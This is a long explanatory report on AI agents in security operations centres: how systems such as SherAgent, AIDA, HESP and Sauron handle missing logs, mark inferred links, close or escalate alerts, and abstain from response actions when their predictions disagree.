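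Changing the agent's working method helped more. In a test on 12 cases, GLM-5.2 with only a search tool left out 31% of the relevant evidence it had seen. This fell to 5% when Liu and colleagues had the agent keep a running reconstruction of the attack and added software that checked each step for supporting evidence before the agent could finish. The agent saw evidence for 82% of steps instead of 86%, but this seems a good trade. The test does not show how much each change contributed. A similar check could reduce how often agents find evidence but fail to cite it, a problem Wang and colleagues measured, though nobody has yet tried it on their cases.

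As a control, Liu and colleagues also gave five models a short, anonymous description of each of 15 cases, with no logs or other evidence, mainly to check whether the models had memorised these public attacks. They turned off the software that normally removes unsupported steps. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and the much older Llama2-7B, never produced an attack story. Qwen2.5-7B invented an attack story in four of the 15 cases.

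This is encouraging, but completely empty logs are the easiest kind of missing data to recognise. The unsupported details that Wang and colleagues found in their review came from a different model, MiniMax-M3, which had thousands of real records but only part of the evidence for the action it was describing. A system could pass a test that uses only empty logs and still invent details when a log is nearly complete.

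## Inferring what missing logs would have shown: SherAgent

When a record is missing, an AI can stop and report the gap, or it can use the remaining records to infer what probably happened. Li, Shen and colleagues built SherAgent to make such inferences. It investigates alerts at the internet company where the Python.exe case took place, and it solves many cases where older tools can no longer trace what happened. It also sometimes connects unrelated events, and the published tests don't show how often.

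### How one missing record breaks a chain

Many investigation tools turn logs into a provenance graph, a map of how programs, files and network addresses affected one another. Each record becomes an arrow that points the way the data moved. *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a query system for these graphs, gives the usual rule for linking two events. If event $e_1$ runs from $u_1$ to $v_1$ and event $e_2$ runs from $u_2$ to $v_2$, then $e_2$ depends on $e_1$ when:

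$$v_1 = u_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{start}(e_1) < \text{end}(e_2)$$

For the second event to depend on the first, the first must end at the program, file or address where the second begins, and it must have started before the second finished. To trace an attack backwards, a tool finds every event that the alert depends on, then every event that those depend on, and so on.

In the Python case, the missing record is the arrow from the script domains.py to Python.exe. Without it, the tool can't trace the alert back to the script or to the recorded download that the script came from.

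The same rule can also create too many connections. If a program reads 500 files and then sends data out, the outgoing data appears to depend on all 500. An AI that searches beyond the recorded links has to avoid adding more false connections.

### Relationships, entities and attributes

Li, Shen and colleagues found missing log data in 11.4% of cases. Harmless activity can produce all three of the classes that they distinguish.

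- A relationship is missing when the log contains two things but not the event that connected them. For example, an employee copies Tmp.zip from a shared folder, and the log shows the new copy but not the read of the original.
- An entity is missing when the log has no usable record of a file or program. A command line may show that someone unpacked an archive that appears nowhere else in the logs.
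- An attribute is missing when the log lacks a detail about something it does contain. If an employee copies a file from a USB stick and unplugs it, the log may no longer show that the drive was removable.

Overloaded collection software can also cause such gaps. *Kellect* (2022), which presents a rival log collector for Windows, reports that a collector called Sealighter began losing data in the second cycle of a test and lost file-system records in the third. Ransomware that rewrites thousands of files could create a similar load when investigators most need the records.

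### The search loop

SherAgent repeats three steps until it finds how the attacker got in or runs out of leads.

A language model first chooses what to look for and fills in a prepared database query. The query searches the whole log, so it can find matching records even if no recorded link leads to them. If the search finds nothing useful, SherAgent widens it, for example by dropping the file's extension and then searching the whole folder.

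The model then reads the command lines and file paths in the results and keeps up to three events that seem most likely to advance the investigation. In the paper's tests, keeping only one event was more accurate but required more searches, while keeping more than three lowered accuracy without reducing the number of searches.

Finally, SherAgent adds the chosen events to a tree that records the investigation. If no record connects a new event to the tree, SherAgent adds a link labelled "potential correlation". It rechecks the whole tree, removes branches that don't seem to belong and chooses the next lead. The investigation succeeds when the tree matches a known way for an attacker to get in, such as a file that a browser downloaded from a recorded web address. If the leads run out first, SherAgent records a failure.

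### The Python alert, link by link

SherAgent first looked for what had started Python.exe. It found that a code editor called Windsurf had started PowerShell, a Windows command tool, which had then started Python.exe. This was normal activity, so SherAgent examined the command lines, which led it to the script and then to a text file, domains.md.

The log listed only Explorer.exe as the creator of the text file. A search without the ".md" ending found nothing useful. A search for the folder name, Revit, found Revit.zip and the record of aria2.exe downloading it.

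| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| aria2.exe downloaded Revit.zip | File record | Observed |
| domains.md came from Revit.zip | Shared folder name | Inferred |
| Python.exe ran the renamed file | Command lines, but no record of the run | Inferred |
| Python.exe contacted the malicious address | Network record | Observed |

The inferred links vary in strength. A command line that names a script is close to direct evidence, although it doesn't prove that the script ran successfully. A shared folder name is much weaker evidence, because people keep unrelated files in the same folder.

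### Test results

Li, Shen and colleagues compared SherAgent with four other systems on 200 real cases from the company. The logs had gaps that broke the chain in 125 cases, were complete in 50, and had too little evidence to find how the attacker got in in the other 25. The researchers labelled the correct answers and checked them with three of the company's analysts.

Success meant identifying the entry point, which is how the attacker got in. The published counts give these rates:

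| System | Solved with broken chains | Solved with complete logs | Claimed to solve an unsolvable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SherAgent | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| The company's earlier AI workflow | 55% | 77% | 76% |
| DepImpact (follows recorded links) | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| ATLAS (looks for known attack patterns) | 7% | 44% | 100% |
| OCR-APT (looks for unusual activity) | 21% | 26% | 100% |

SherAgent succeeded in 92.2% of the 175 solvable cases, the earlier AI workflow in 61.1% and DepImpact in 28.5%. The figures for the two AI systems are averages of three runs.

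DepImpact's fall from 100% to 0% shows how much a tool can depend on unbroken links. But the scoring was generous to the three older tools, which received credit for a correct entry point even if they also named wrong ones. DepImpact produced incorrect results in 166 of the 175 solvable cases.

The results for unsolvable cases are also a reason for caution about claims that a system no longer makes up findings. *OCR-APT* (2025) describes an early version that wrote a whole report from one prompt and often invented content. According to the paper, splitting the work into smaller steps "fully mitigates" this. But in the SherAgent tests, which used different data, OCR-APT named an entry point in every case where the answer could not be found.

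Broken chains made up 71% of the solvable test cases, compared with 11.4% of the company's normal work. If the test had contained only 11.4% broken chains, and success rates on broken and intact chains had stayed the same, SherAgent would have succeeded on about 98% of cases and the earlier AI workflow on about 74%. The estimate for SherAgent roughly agrees with daily spot checks of 980 live alerts, in which it succeeded more than 96% of the time. The paper's conclusion reports a gain of 34.9 points by comparing that 96% with the earlier workflow's 61.1% on the harder test. When both systems were measured on that test, SherAgent's gain was 31.1 points.

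A SherAgent investigation cost about $0.10 and took 185 seconds, compared with $0.16 and 393 seconds for the earlier workflow. With three other language models, SherAgent still solved 85% to 91% of cases, so the design probably matters more than the model. The researchers did not test SherAgent with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much the prepared searches, the filtering and the tree each contribute.

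SherAgent recovered from missing relationships in 93.9% of cases, missing attributes in 88.9% and missing entities in 78.3%. Missing entities may be the hardest to recover from because a search has less to match.

When SherAgent gave an incorrect result or none, the main cause was expired logs (61.8%). Inference can't recover an attack if the company has deleted every trace of how it began. Irrelevant records caused another 33.8% of the errors. In one failed case, the folder search for a script returned so many temporary files that SherAgent never found the original archive. Unsupported judgments by the language model caused only 3.6%.

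### False links

In another case, SherAgent traced a malicious connection to several Edge browser processes. The logs did not show which one was responsible, so SherAgent chose the process closest in time and reported the wrong chain. A better report would have listed all the candidates and stated that the logs were not enough to identify the responsible one.

The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Its success rate is based on whether a report identifies the entry point, so a report could name the right download and still contain a false link in the path to it. The researchers didn't count correct answers that they judged to be hallucinated, but they published no error rate for the "potential correlation" links.

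The closest figure is that SherAgent claimed to solve an unsolvable case in seven of 75 runs (9%). Those runs covered only 25 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. Comparing the 9% with the earlier workflow's 76% is unfair to that workflow, because the researchers chose these cases from among its false successes.

To measure false links directly, researchers could delete a known link from complete logs and count how often the AI connects the wrong events. They would need reference data that show which events caused which. DiagChain would not be enough, because Liu and colleagues note that most of its reference links record only the order of events.

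### When the system leaves gaps open

*LODESTONE* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It matches recorded events to attack steps described in published threat reports and leaves events unmatched if no description fits. Each step in its own report cites both the events and the published description.

In 27 staged attacks, LODESTONE reported 70% of the facts in the reference accounts, compared with 49% for the best general-purpose agent. But in tests on harmless activity, 15 of its 44 reports (34%) described an attack. The rate was 36% to 86% for the general-purpose agents that produced reports.

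An AI can cite real records and still give a false account, because it has to interpret them. In a case involving ransomware called Melka, the log showed that a file had been renamed with the ending ".fun". Huang and colleagues count this as evidence of encryption, since Melka is known to rename files after encrypting them. That is reasonable once other evidence points to Melka, but the record shows only a new name. A report should mark the rename as observed and the encryption as inferred.

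### How much a resemblance proves

In *Bridging the Gap*, a talk on digital forensics, Bollé gives an example from online fraud. Two cases with similar, unusual names in their email addresses probably had the same culprit. Two other addresses, built from variations on "rent" and "Airbnb", were just as similar, but the investigators did not link those cases because the words are common.

The same is true of folder names. In a hypothetical example, an archive has a 5% chance of being the source of a suspicious file. If it is the source, there is a 90% chance that the two share a folder name. If it isn't, they share a rare name such as "Revit" 0.1% of the time. Finding the same rare name then gives:

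$$P(\text{source} \mid \text{same name}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 98\%$$

If the folder is called "Downloads" and unrelated files share that name 30% of the time, the result is only 14%.

An attacker can also create the resemblance. Suppose that, when the archive isn't the source, there is a 5% chance that the attacker put it in the folder to mislead investigators. The 98% then falls to about 48%, because a rare name makes coincidence unlikely but does little to rule out deliberate deception.

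SherAgent should therefore test the link before relying on it. Casey (2025), in teaching material on digital forensics, recommends predicting what else investigators should find if each explanation were true, and then searching for it. If domains.md came from Revit.zip, a surviving copy of the archive should contain an identical file. If it doesn't, SherAgent should remove the link. Finding a second file with "Revit" in its path would add little support for the link, because a decoy could produce that too.

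### Marking inferred links

US intelligence agencies have faced the same problem in written reports. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies (ODNI), requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments. Analysts must state any assumption that fills an important gap and explain what would change if it were wrong. They should also consider other plausible explanations.

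For the Revit link, an AI's report could read:

> We infer that domains.md probably came from Revit.zip because both are associated with a folder named Revit. We found no record of the unpacking, so someone may have copied the file there from elsewhere. If so, the download from aria2.exe may not be how the attacker got in.

Software that shortens the report has to keep the mark. If a summary reads "the attacker got in through Revit.zip", the analyst can't tell that two of the four links were inferred. If each inferred link had a 90% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the chain would have only an 81% chance of being right.

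Software can check some of the observed claims. *Holmes* (2026) describes an agent that investigates floods of malicious traffic and must quote its evidence word for word. A program can confirm that the quotation exists, but not that the conclusion follows from it.

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, goes further and gives each claim in an incident report a weight based on its type of evidence. A claim from a tool's output has a weight near 1, and an inference has less. Leaving aside contradicted claims and alternative perspectives, the score is:

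$$S = \frac{\text{weight of supported claims}}{\text{weight of supported claims} + \text{weight of unsupported claims}}$$

A report that scores 0.80 or above goes ahead. Kamelhar suggests pushing the weight of inferences towards zero to require observed evidence before any action. But under this formula, lowering the weight can let a poorly supported report pass. Take a report with one supported observation of weight 1 and nine unsupported inferences. If each inference has a weight of 0.5, the score is 1/5.5, or about 0.18, and the report fails. If each has a weight of zero, the inferences drop out of the calculation, so the score rises to 1 and the report passes.

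Kamelhar tested the method on factual claims checked against Wikipedia, not on incident reports. The labels are still useful, but before authorising an action, a SOC should check the links that the action depends on rather than rely on an average score.

### What an inferred link can justify

Some actions don't depend on the inferred links. In the Python case, the recorded connection to a malicious address could justify isolating the computer, even if SherAgent was wrong about Revit.zip.

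An inferred link is enough to justify actions that do little harm if the link is false. The AI could search other computers for the same archive, save logs that are about to expire, or ask an analyst to examine the file. It should not delete every copy of the archive or wipe the computers that hold it. It also should not report that blocking the download site has shut the attacker out, because the real entry point might still be open.

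The decision is harder when waiting is also dangerous. If ransomware is spreading and an inferred link points to a second office computer, briefly isolating that computer may be worth the risk even at 48%. The AI should record that the isolation is based on an inference and ask an analyst to confirm or reverse it within, say, half an hour. If the computer runs a patient monitor, the same link would justify only an urgent call to the analyst.

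## Alert triage: when there is enough evidence to close a case

When a triage system labels an alert "benign", it closes the alert and usually nobody looks at it again, so a mistake caused by missing evidence will probably go uncorrected. A wrong escalation wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst can still correct it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, introduced ALERT-BENCH, a test of how often AI agents wrongly close alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded company logs through Wazuh, a system that stores logs and raises alerts. They gave each agent one alert at a time. The agent had to search the logs itself and then dismiss or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

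The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then decides.
- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one after seeing the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers checking questions before it revises its decision.

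Direct-Prompt did best and used the least computation, but it still dismissed 40% of the attack alerts. CoVe used the most and dismissed 70%.

### How the agents closed real attacks

The agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when none of their searches found any records:

| Approach | Attacks dismissed when a search found records | Attacks dismissed when no search did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 28% | 80% |
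| ReAct | 30% | 99% |
| Self-Refine | 38% | 96% |

Across all five approaches, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 937 of those (81.6%) were benign. Since 82.0% of all the alerts were benign, closing an alert after an empty search was no more reliable than closing one at random.

ALERT-BENCH did not remove any logs, so the searches came back empty because of what the agents chose to look for, and at least one approach escalated 199 of the 225 attacks. Empty searches were linked to dismissals but may not have caused them, since attacks that leave few related records may also be harder to recognise. But in a SOC with missing logs, agents would get empty results more often.

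Searching more did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86% of attacks when every search found something, but only 12% after two empty results. It apparently treated each empty result as further evidence that the alert was benign.

Self-review made the decisions worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, usually without retrieving any new records. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert. In four of the five approaches, they ran fewer searches that found records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

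### How AIDA reaches a verdict

The same researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among three language-model roles and an ordinary program.

1. The Strategist chooses a search and the program, called the Executor, runs it. The Executor writes the result to a ledger, which no role can edit afterwards. The ledger distinguishes a search that found records, one that found none and one that failed.
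2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict, called a thesis. It cites the ledger entries that support the thesis and states its confidence.
3. The Adversary sees the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis, or name missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge either decides or orders another round, with instructions on what to look for. The ledger carries over, and the Strategist gets five more searches. After three rounds the Judge must decide.

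The Judge escalates an alert only when there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

In one case, a user logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that all the logins came from one internal address, that none had failed, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. But the absence of failed logins is evidence only if the log records them. If the SOC collected only successful logins, the same reasoning could close an alert about someone guessing passwords.

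### Where the improvement came from

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3%), compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt, and escalated 12 benign alerts. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Catching every attack would have required sending at least 18.0%, the share of alerts that were attacks. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost $0.11, roughly the same as CoVe and seven times as much as the cheapest approach.

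It is less clear that the debate between the roles prevented missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, every investigation ended in the first round, so the Judge never asked for more evidence. It overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly rejecting the escalation of a benign alert. The Judge therefore reduced false alarms but did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed.

The researchers also removed roles one at a time, on 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The published rates correspond to these counts:

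| Version | Attacks missed | Benign alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| No Judge (Adversary decides) | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| No Adversary | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which are a rough measure of cost. Its instructions may explain much of this. The instructions are to try other searches when results are sparse, and not to conclude that an alert is benign from a lack of supporting events. The researchers kept these instructions in every version, so their effect is unknown. A SOC could first try them in its existing agent at little cost.

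The test also had a shortcut. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, fewer of each than AIDA. Nobody told the agents about this pattern, and real web servers produce many harmless errors. Still, a high score on this test is weak evidence that an agent can weigh incomplete evidence.

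The results from a second set of logs, with more varied attacks, are more convincing. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks there and escalated two benign alerts. In the attack it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence and couldn't correct the mistake, because they hadn't seen the missing record either.

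Results also depended heavily on the model. The small Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of 54 attacks. Extra rounds helped GPT-OSS 120B correct seven wrong decisions without changing any correct ones to wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 wrong decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that all their logs come from one family of datasets. AIDA also had no access to records of approved maintenance or of each account's purpose, which some alerts require. They have not yet tested how analysts use the ledger.

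### When to stop searching

AIDA lets language models judge whether an investigation is complete. In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) gave that decision to ordinary software. They tested small models that a SOC can run on its own hardware, using simulated alerts with eight possible causes.

When two mid-sized models investigated on their own, they labeled 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action as benign. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, requested another search in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the evidence was overwhelming.

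HESP keeps a probability for each possible cause and updates it after each search. It can close the investigation once one cause reaches 80% and at least one current observation supports that cause. HESP records failed queries but does not change the probabilities because of them. If the incident changes, HESP resets the probabilities, so old observations no longer count. When HESP chose the searches and could end the investigation, none of the five models classified an incident that needed action as benign.

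The probabilities came from practice runs in the same simulator, where the results of a successful search could be trusted. In a SOC that had silently lost some records, HESP would count a "normal" result as evidence unless its probabilities allowed for incomplete logs.

### What "no sign of compromise" has to cover

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, which checks whether AI agents have done their tasks properly. One of its rules is useful for triage. If a requirement concerns all or none of the items in a set, the evidence must cover every item.

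Before an agent reports "no sign of compromise", it should define which computers, period and kinds of record the claim covers, because the claim applies to all of them. Suppose a SOC wants to know whether an attacker used a stolen password on any of a hospital's 40 finance computers last week. The agent finds nothing suspicious on 37, but the other three sent no logs after Saturday. It can report no sign of compromise on the 37, but it must list the other three as unknown after Saturday.

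By default, Sauron makes a separate model call to check coverage only when it is judging eight or more requirements together. A SOC should run this check on every proposed closure. The check assumes that the agent's claims are true, so "I searched every sign-in" would pass even if the log had silently lost some. The check therefore needs the completeness labels described earlier.

Sauron also has a rule that would be dangerous in triage: it treats a requirement as met when there is nothing for it to apply to. A spreadsheet with no negative numbers meets a requirement about how to format them. By the same logic, "every outside connection went to a known address" is true of an empty network log.

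In a test with 637 planted failures, Sauron detected 97% and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean cases. The test used personal-assistant tasks, and the researchers did not measure how much the coverage rule contributed.

### Weak signals in complete logs

Full coverage is not enough if the agent doesn't recognise what it finds. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) placed 74 kinds of attack in the logs of simulated companies, among harmless events that looked suspicious, such as logins by travelling employees. Five agent designs using GPT-5.5 investigated the logs.

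The agents reported 82% to 88% of the attack's indicators, such as addresses and domains. But only 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported belonged to the attack. A SOC that automatically blocked every reported indicator would block many harmless addresses.

Adding noise made little difference. When the researchers tripled the misleading events for the ReAct agent, the share of correct indicators fell from 69% to 67%. Tripling the ordinary activity lowered it to 65%.

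The agents had more trouble with slow attacks. In an invoice fraud spread over weeks of normal-looking emails, they found between 37% and 76% of the attack events, depending on the design. In several slow attacks, they noticed the first suspicious event but did not follow what happened later. They also struggled with employees who downloaded many files before resigning, because each login and download was legitimate on its own. An agent should therefore search a long enough period and compare the person's activity with their normal behavior before it closes such a case.

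Every LEGION case contains an attack, so the test can't measure how often an agent would wrongly close an alert or correctly clear a benign one. Amouyal and colleagues are still working on a comparison with human investigators.

### Why triage needs a third verdict

An agent that must choose between malicious and benign has no accurate answer when the evidence supports neither. AIDA has this problem in its last round, where the Judge's instructions define confidence below 0.5 to mean that it would prefer more evidence but has to commit anyway. An analyst can't tell from a low number which evidence is missing or whether the available evidence conflicts.

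Sauron also has only two verdicts. If it runs out of searches before it can decide, it marks the requirement "unmet" and adds a marker that evidence is missing. This is a sensible default for deciding whether an agent deserves credit for a task. In triage, its effect depends on how the SOC words the requirement. An undecided alert stays open if the requirement is "this alert is benign", but is closed if the requirement is "this alert is malicious". If the case-management software copies only the verdict, the analyst doesn't see the marker, and "unmet" looks like a finding, much as Cloudflare's zero looked like a real score.

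Commercial products handle insufficient evidence differently. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that labels each alert a true or false positive and gives a confidence level. By default, the agent waits five minutes before investigating so that late events can arrive, and customers can extend the wait to 20 minutes. This wait helps with short delays but not with one that lasts most of a day. In *Alert Auto Triage*, Stellar Cyber describes an "inconclusive" verdict for insufficient or conflicting evidence and tells users to review those alerts themselves. Microsoft lets human analysts close a Sentinel incident as "undetermined".

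A forced "benign" verdict can also affect later cases. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* explains that closing a case as a false positive may cause the software to close similar cases automatically. The software excludes inconclusive cases from both automation and training. Without an "inconclusive" option, one missing log could lead to a series of wrong closures, including some where the evidence was available.

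But an agent can also overuse the third verdict. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, let models answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or ask for another round of searches. They tested each model 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period, first with only a summary of the logs and then with searches:

| Model | Attack called benign, summary only | Attack called benign, with searches | Quiet period called uncertain, with searches |
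|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 14% |

Given only the summary, GPT-5-mini sensibly answered "uncertain" every time. With searches, it identified the attack every time but never cleared the quiet period, so an analyst would have to review every harmless alert. These results come from repeated runs on just two sets of logs, so they measure each model's consistency, not its accuracy across many alerts.

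One way to limit overuse of inconclusive verdicts is to make the agent justify each one with more than a statement that further investigation is needed. It should name the missing or conflicting evidence, say how that evidence could change the verdict, and suggest where to get it.

### A verdict for an alert with no network log

Suppose at 09:14 a hospital's endpoint software reports a new program, labelhelper.exe, on a pharmacy computer. The network log for that building stops at 08:50. As in the first section's example, 10% of such programs are malicious, 80% of malicious ones contact an outside server, and benign ones never do.

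The agent can check two other sources. The firewall at the hospital's internet connection records 95% of outside contacts, but its log takes 30 minutes to obtain. The software team can check its list of approved installations in five minutes. We assume that the list contains 70% of benign programs and no malicious ones.

Liu and Wang rank searches by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty for their cost. For a probability $p$ that the program is malicious, the uncertainty in bits is:

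$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. At 10% it is 0.47. The firewall log has a 7.6% chance of showing a contact, which would settle the case. Otherwise the risk falls to 2.6%, where the uncertainty is 0.17. The approved list has a 63% chance of clearing the program. Otherwise the risk rises to 27%, where the uncertainty is 0.84. The expected reductions are:

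$$\text{firewall: } 0.47 - 0.924 \times 0.17 \approx 0.31, \qquad \text{list: } 0.47 - 0.37 \times 0.84 \approx 0.16$$

The firewall log would reveal about twice as much but takes six times as long, so the agent should ask the software team first and request the firewall log at the same time if it can. While it waits, the agent could give this verdict:

| Part of the verdict | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Inconclusive. The on-duty analyst received the case at 09:20. |
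| Known | labelhelper.exe started at 09:14 from the Downloads folder. Endpoint records are complete up to 09:18 and show no other new programs. |
| Unknown | Whether the program contacted an outside server. The network log has no records after 08:50, so the lack of a recorded contact is not evidence that the program is safe. |
| What would settle it | The exact file on the approved list would support closing the case. An outside contact in the firewall log would point to an attack. If neither turns up, the estimated risk is about 8% and the analyst should decide. |
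| Safe to do now | Save the file and the endpoint logs. Search other computers for the same file. Keep similar alerts open. |
| Needs approval | Isolating the computer, because pharmacists use it to dispense medicines. |
| Next review | 09:50, or as soon as new evidence arrives. |

The review time matters because the program may still be running. If the firewall log hasn't arrived by 09:50, the analyst should decide without it whether to isolate the computer. If the program starts changing many files before then, the agent should call the analyst immediately.

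## A response planner that declines to act when its predictions disagree

Even if a verdict stays "inconclusive" for an hour, the computer is still either on the network or off it. An AI that can act therefore needs a rule for each level of risk, based on the harm each mistake would cause.

Suppose that escalating a case costs 5 units, missing an attack costs 100 and isolating a healthy computer costs 40. If $p$ is the probability that the program is malicious, the average costs are:

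$$\text{dismiss: } 100p, \qquad \text{isolate: } 40(1-p), \qquad \text{escalate: } 5$$

Dismissing is cheapest when 100p < 5, so below 5%. Isolating is cheapest when 40(1 − p) < 5, so above 87.5%. Between those two points the AI should escalate. Applied to the sensor example from the first section, where a search of the network log found nothing, the rule gives:

| Sensor | Risk | Dismiss | Isolate | Escalate | Cheapest |
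|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2.6% | 2.6 | 39.0 | 5 | Dismiss |
| Even chance of being off | 6.4% | 6.4 | 37.4 | 5 | Escalate |
| Off | 10% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 5 | Escalate |

An agent that wrongly assumes the sensor was working will close a case that it should have passed on.

The thresholds assume that escalation always resolves the case correctly and that a real attack does no further harm while the analyst works. If a real attack does 10 units of harm during the wait, the expected loss from escalating is 5 + 10p. The AI should then dismiss when p is below 5.6% and isolate when p is above 70%. The thresholds would shift by the same amount if the analyst missed one real attack in ten.

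The rule also needs a probability, but a language model that writes a response plan doesn't supply a reliable one. One substitute is to ask the model for several predictions and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

### Candidates, predictions and a score

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use this idea in a planner that recommends how to recover a network after an attack. It repeats these steps:

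1. The model reads the logs, a description of the network and the actions taken so far, and writes several candidates for the next action.
2. Software can check the candidates against system constraints, such as keeping a service available to customers.
3. For each candidate, the model predicts how much time the recovery would still need afterwards. This is the lookahead.
4. Software turns the spread of these predictions into a consistency score.
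5. If the score is above a threshold, the planner picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, gets outside feedback on the action it would have picked, adds the feedback to the prompt and starts again.

The feedback can come from a security expert or from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network in which software can try an action safely. Learning from text in the prompt without changing the model is called in-context learning.

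For $N$ candidates with predicted remaining times $T_1$ to $T_N$ and an average of $\bar{T}$, the consistency score is:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar{T})^2\right)$$

The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. The constant β controls how fast it falls. The formula leaves out the system constraints, which a SOC would have to add.

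In their experiment, Hammar and colleagues used three candidates, a β of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9, and counted time in actions. With these settings, if the predictions are whole numbers, the planner acts only when all three are identical. In an example meant to show agreement, the paper has the model propose isolating a database server, blocking the attacker's address or updating the firewall, and predict 10, 12 and 11 remaining actions. These predictions score 0.548, so the planner would abstain. Even predictions of 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82.

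The score compares only the predicted times, not the actions. If the model predicts six more actions after "disconnect the server" and six more after "wipe the server", the two predictions agree perfectly, although wiping destroys the evidence. Only a constraint such as "copy the disk before wiping it" would account for the difference.

### What the threshold guarantees

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time to finish the recovery, such as patching a flaw that doesn't exist. To set the threshold, they collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the planner's preferred action was hallucinated, and calculated each set's score.

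Their first theorem uses $n$ such sets and a tolerated risk κ. It sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\kappa) \rceil$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the planner always abstains. The theorem then guarantees:

$$P(\text{planner acts} \mid \text{its preferred action is hallucinated}) \le \kappa$$

With 100 sets and a κ of 5%, $k$ is 96. A new hallucinated case is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 101 chance of scoring above the 96th. The theorem assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, so the incidents used for calibration must resemble the ones the planner will face.

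This guarantee is easy to misread. It limits how often the planner acts when its preferred action is bad, which is different from the share of its actions that are bad. Suppose that 30% of preferred actions are hallucinated and that the planner acts on half of the good ones. Then:

$$P(\text{hallucinated} \mid \text{planner acts}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.50} \approx 4\%$$

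If the planner acted on only 5% of the good actions, the result would be 30%, no better than with no score, and the theorem would still hold. A SOC therefore also needs to measure how often the planner abstains from good actions.

### What feedback guarantees

The second theorem is about regret, the recovery progress lost by trying an action other than the best one. After $K$ rounds of feedback on the same step, the expected total regret is at most:

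$$C\sqrt{|A|\,K\ln K}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $C$ is a fixed constant. The total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Between 20 and 2,000 rounds, the upper bound on the average falls about sixfold. If there is a single best action, the planner eventually proposes only that action, so its predictions agree and it stops abstaining.

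The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model must choose each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The feedback must be a number that on average equals the action's true effect on recovery time, but in the experiment it was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work. The set of possible actions must also be finite, and when actions are written as free text, the set is so large that the limit is very loose. Operators also can't wait for 2,000 rounds during an attack. Hammar and colleagues suggest that an operator can stop the loop if the predictions still disagree after 2 to 10 rounds.

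### Results on 25 incidents

The researchers tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. Recovery meant containing the attack, assessing its scope, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. One action could complete more than one of these stages.

The planner took 12.02 actions on average to complete a recovery, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three large general-purpose models tested. All three date from 2025, so the gap may not hold for current models. When the planner could not abstain, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. With both lookahead and feedback removed, recovery took 21 actions. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

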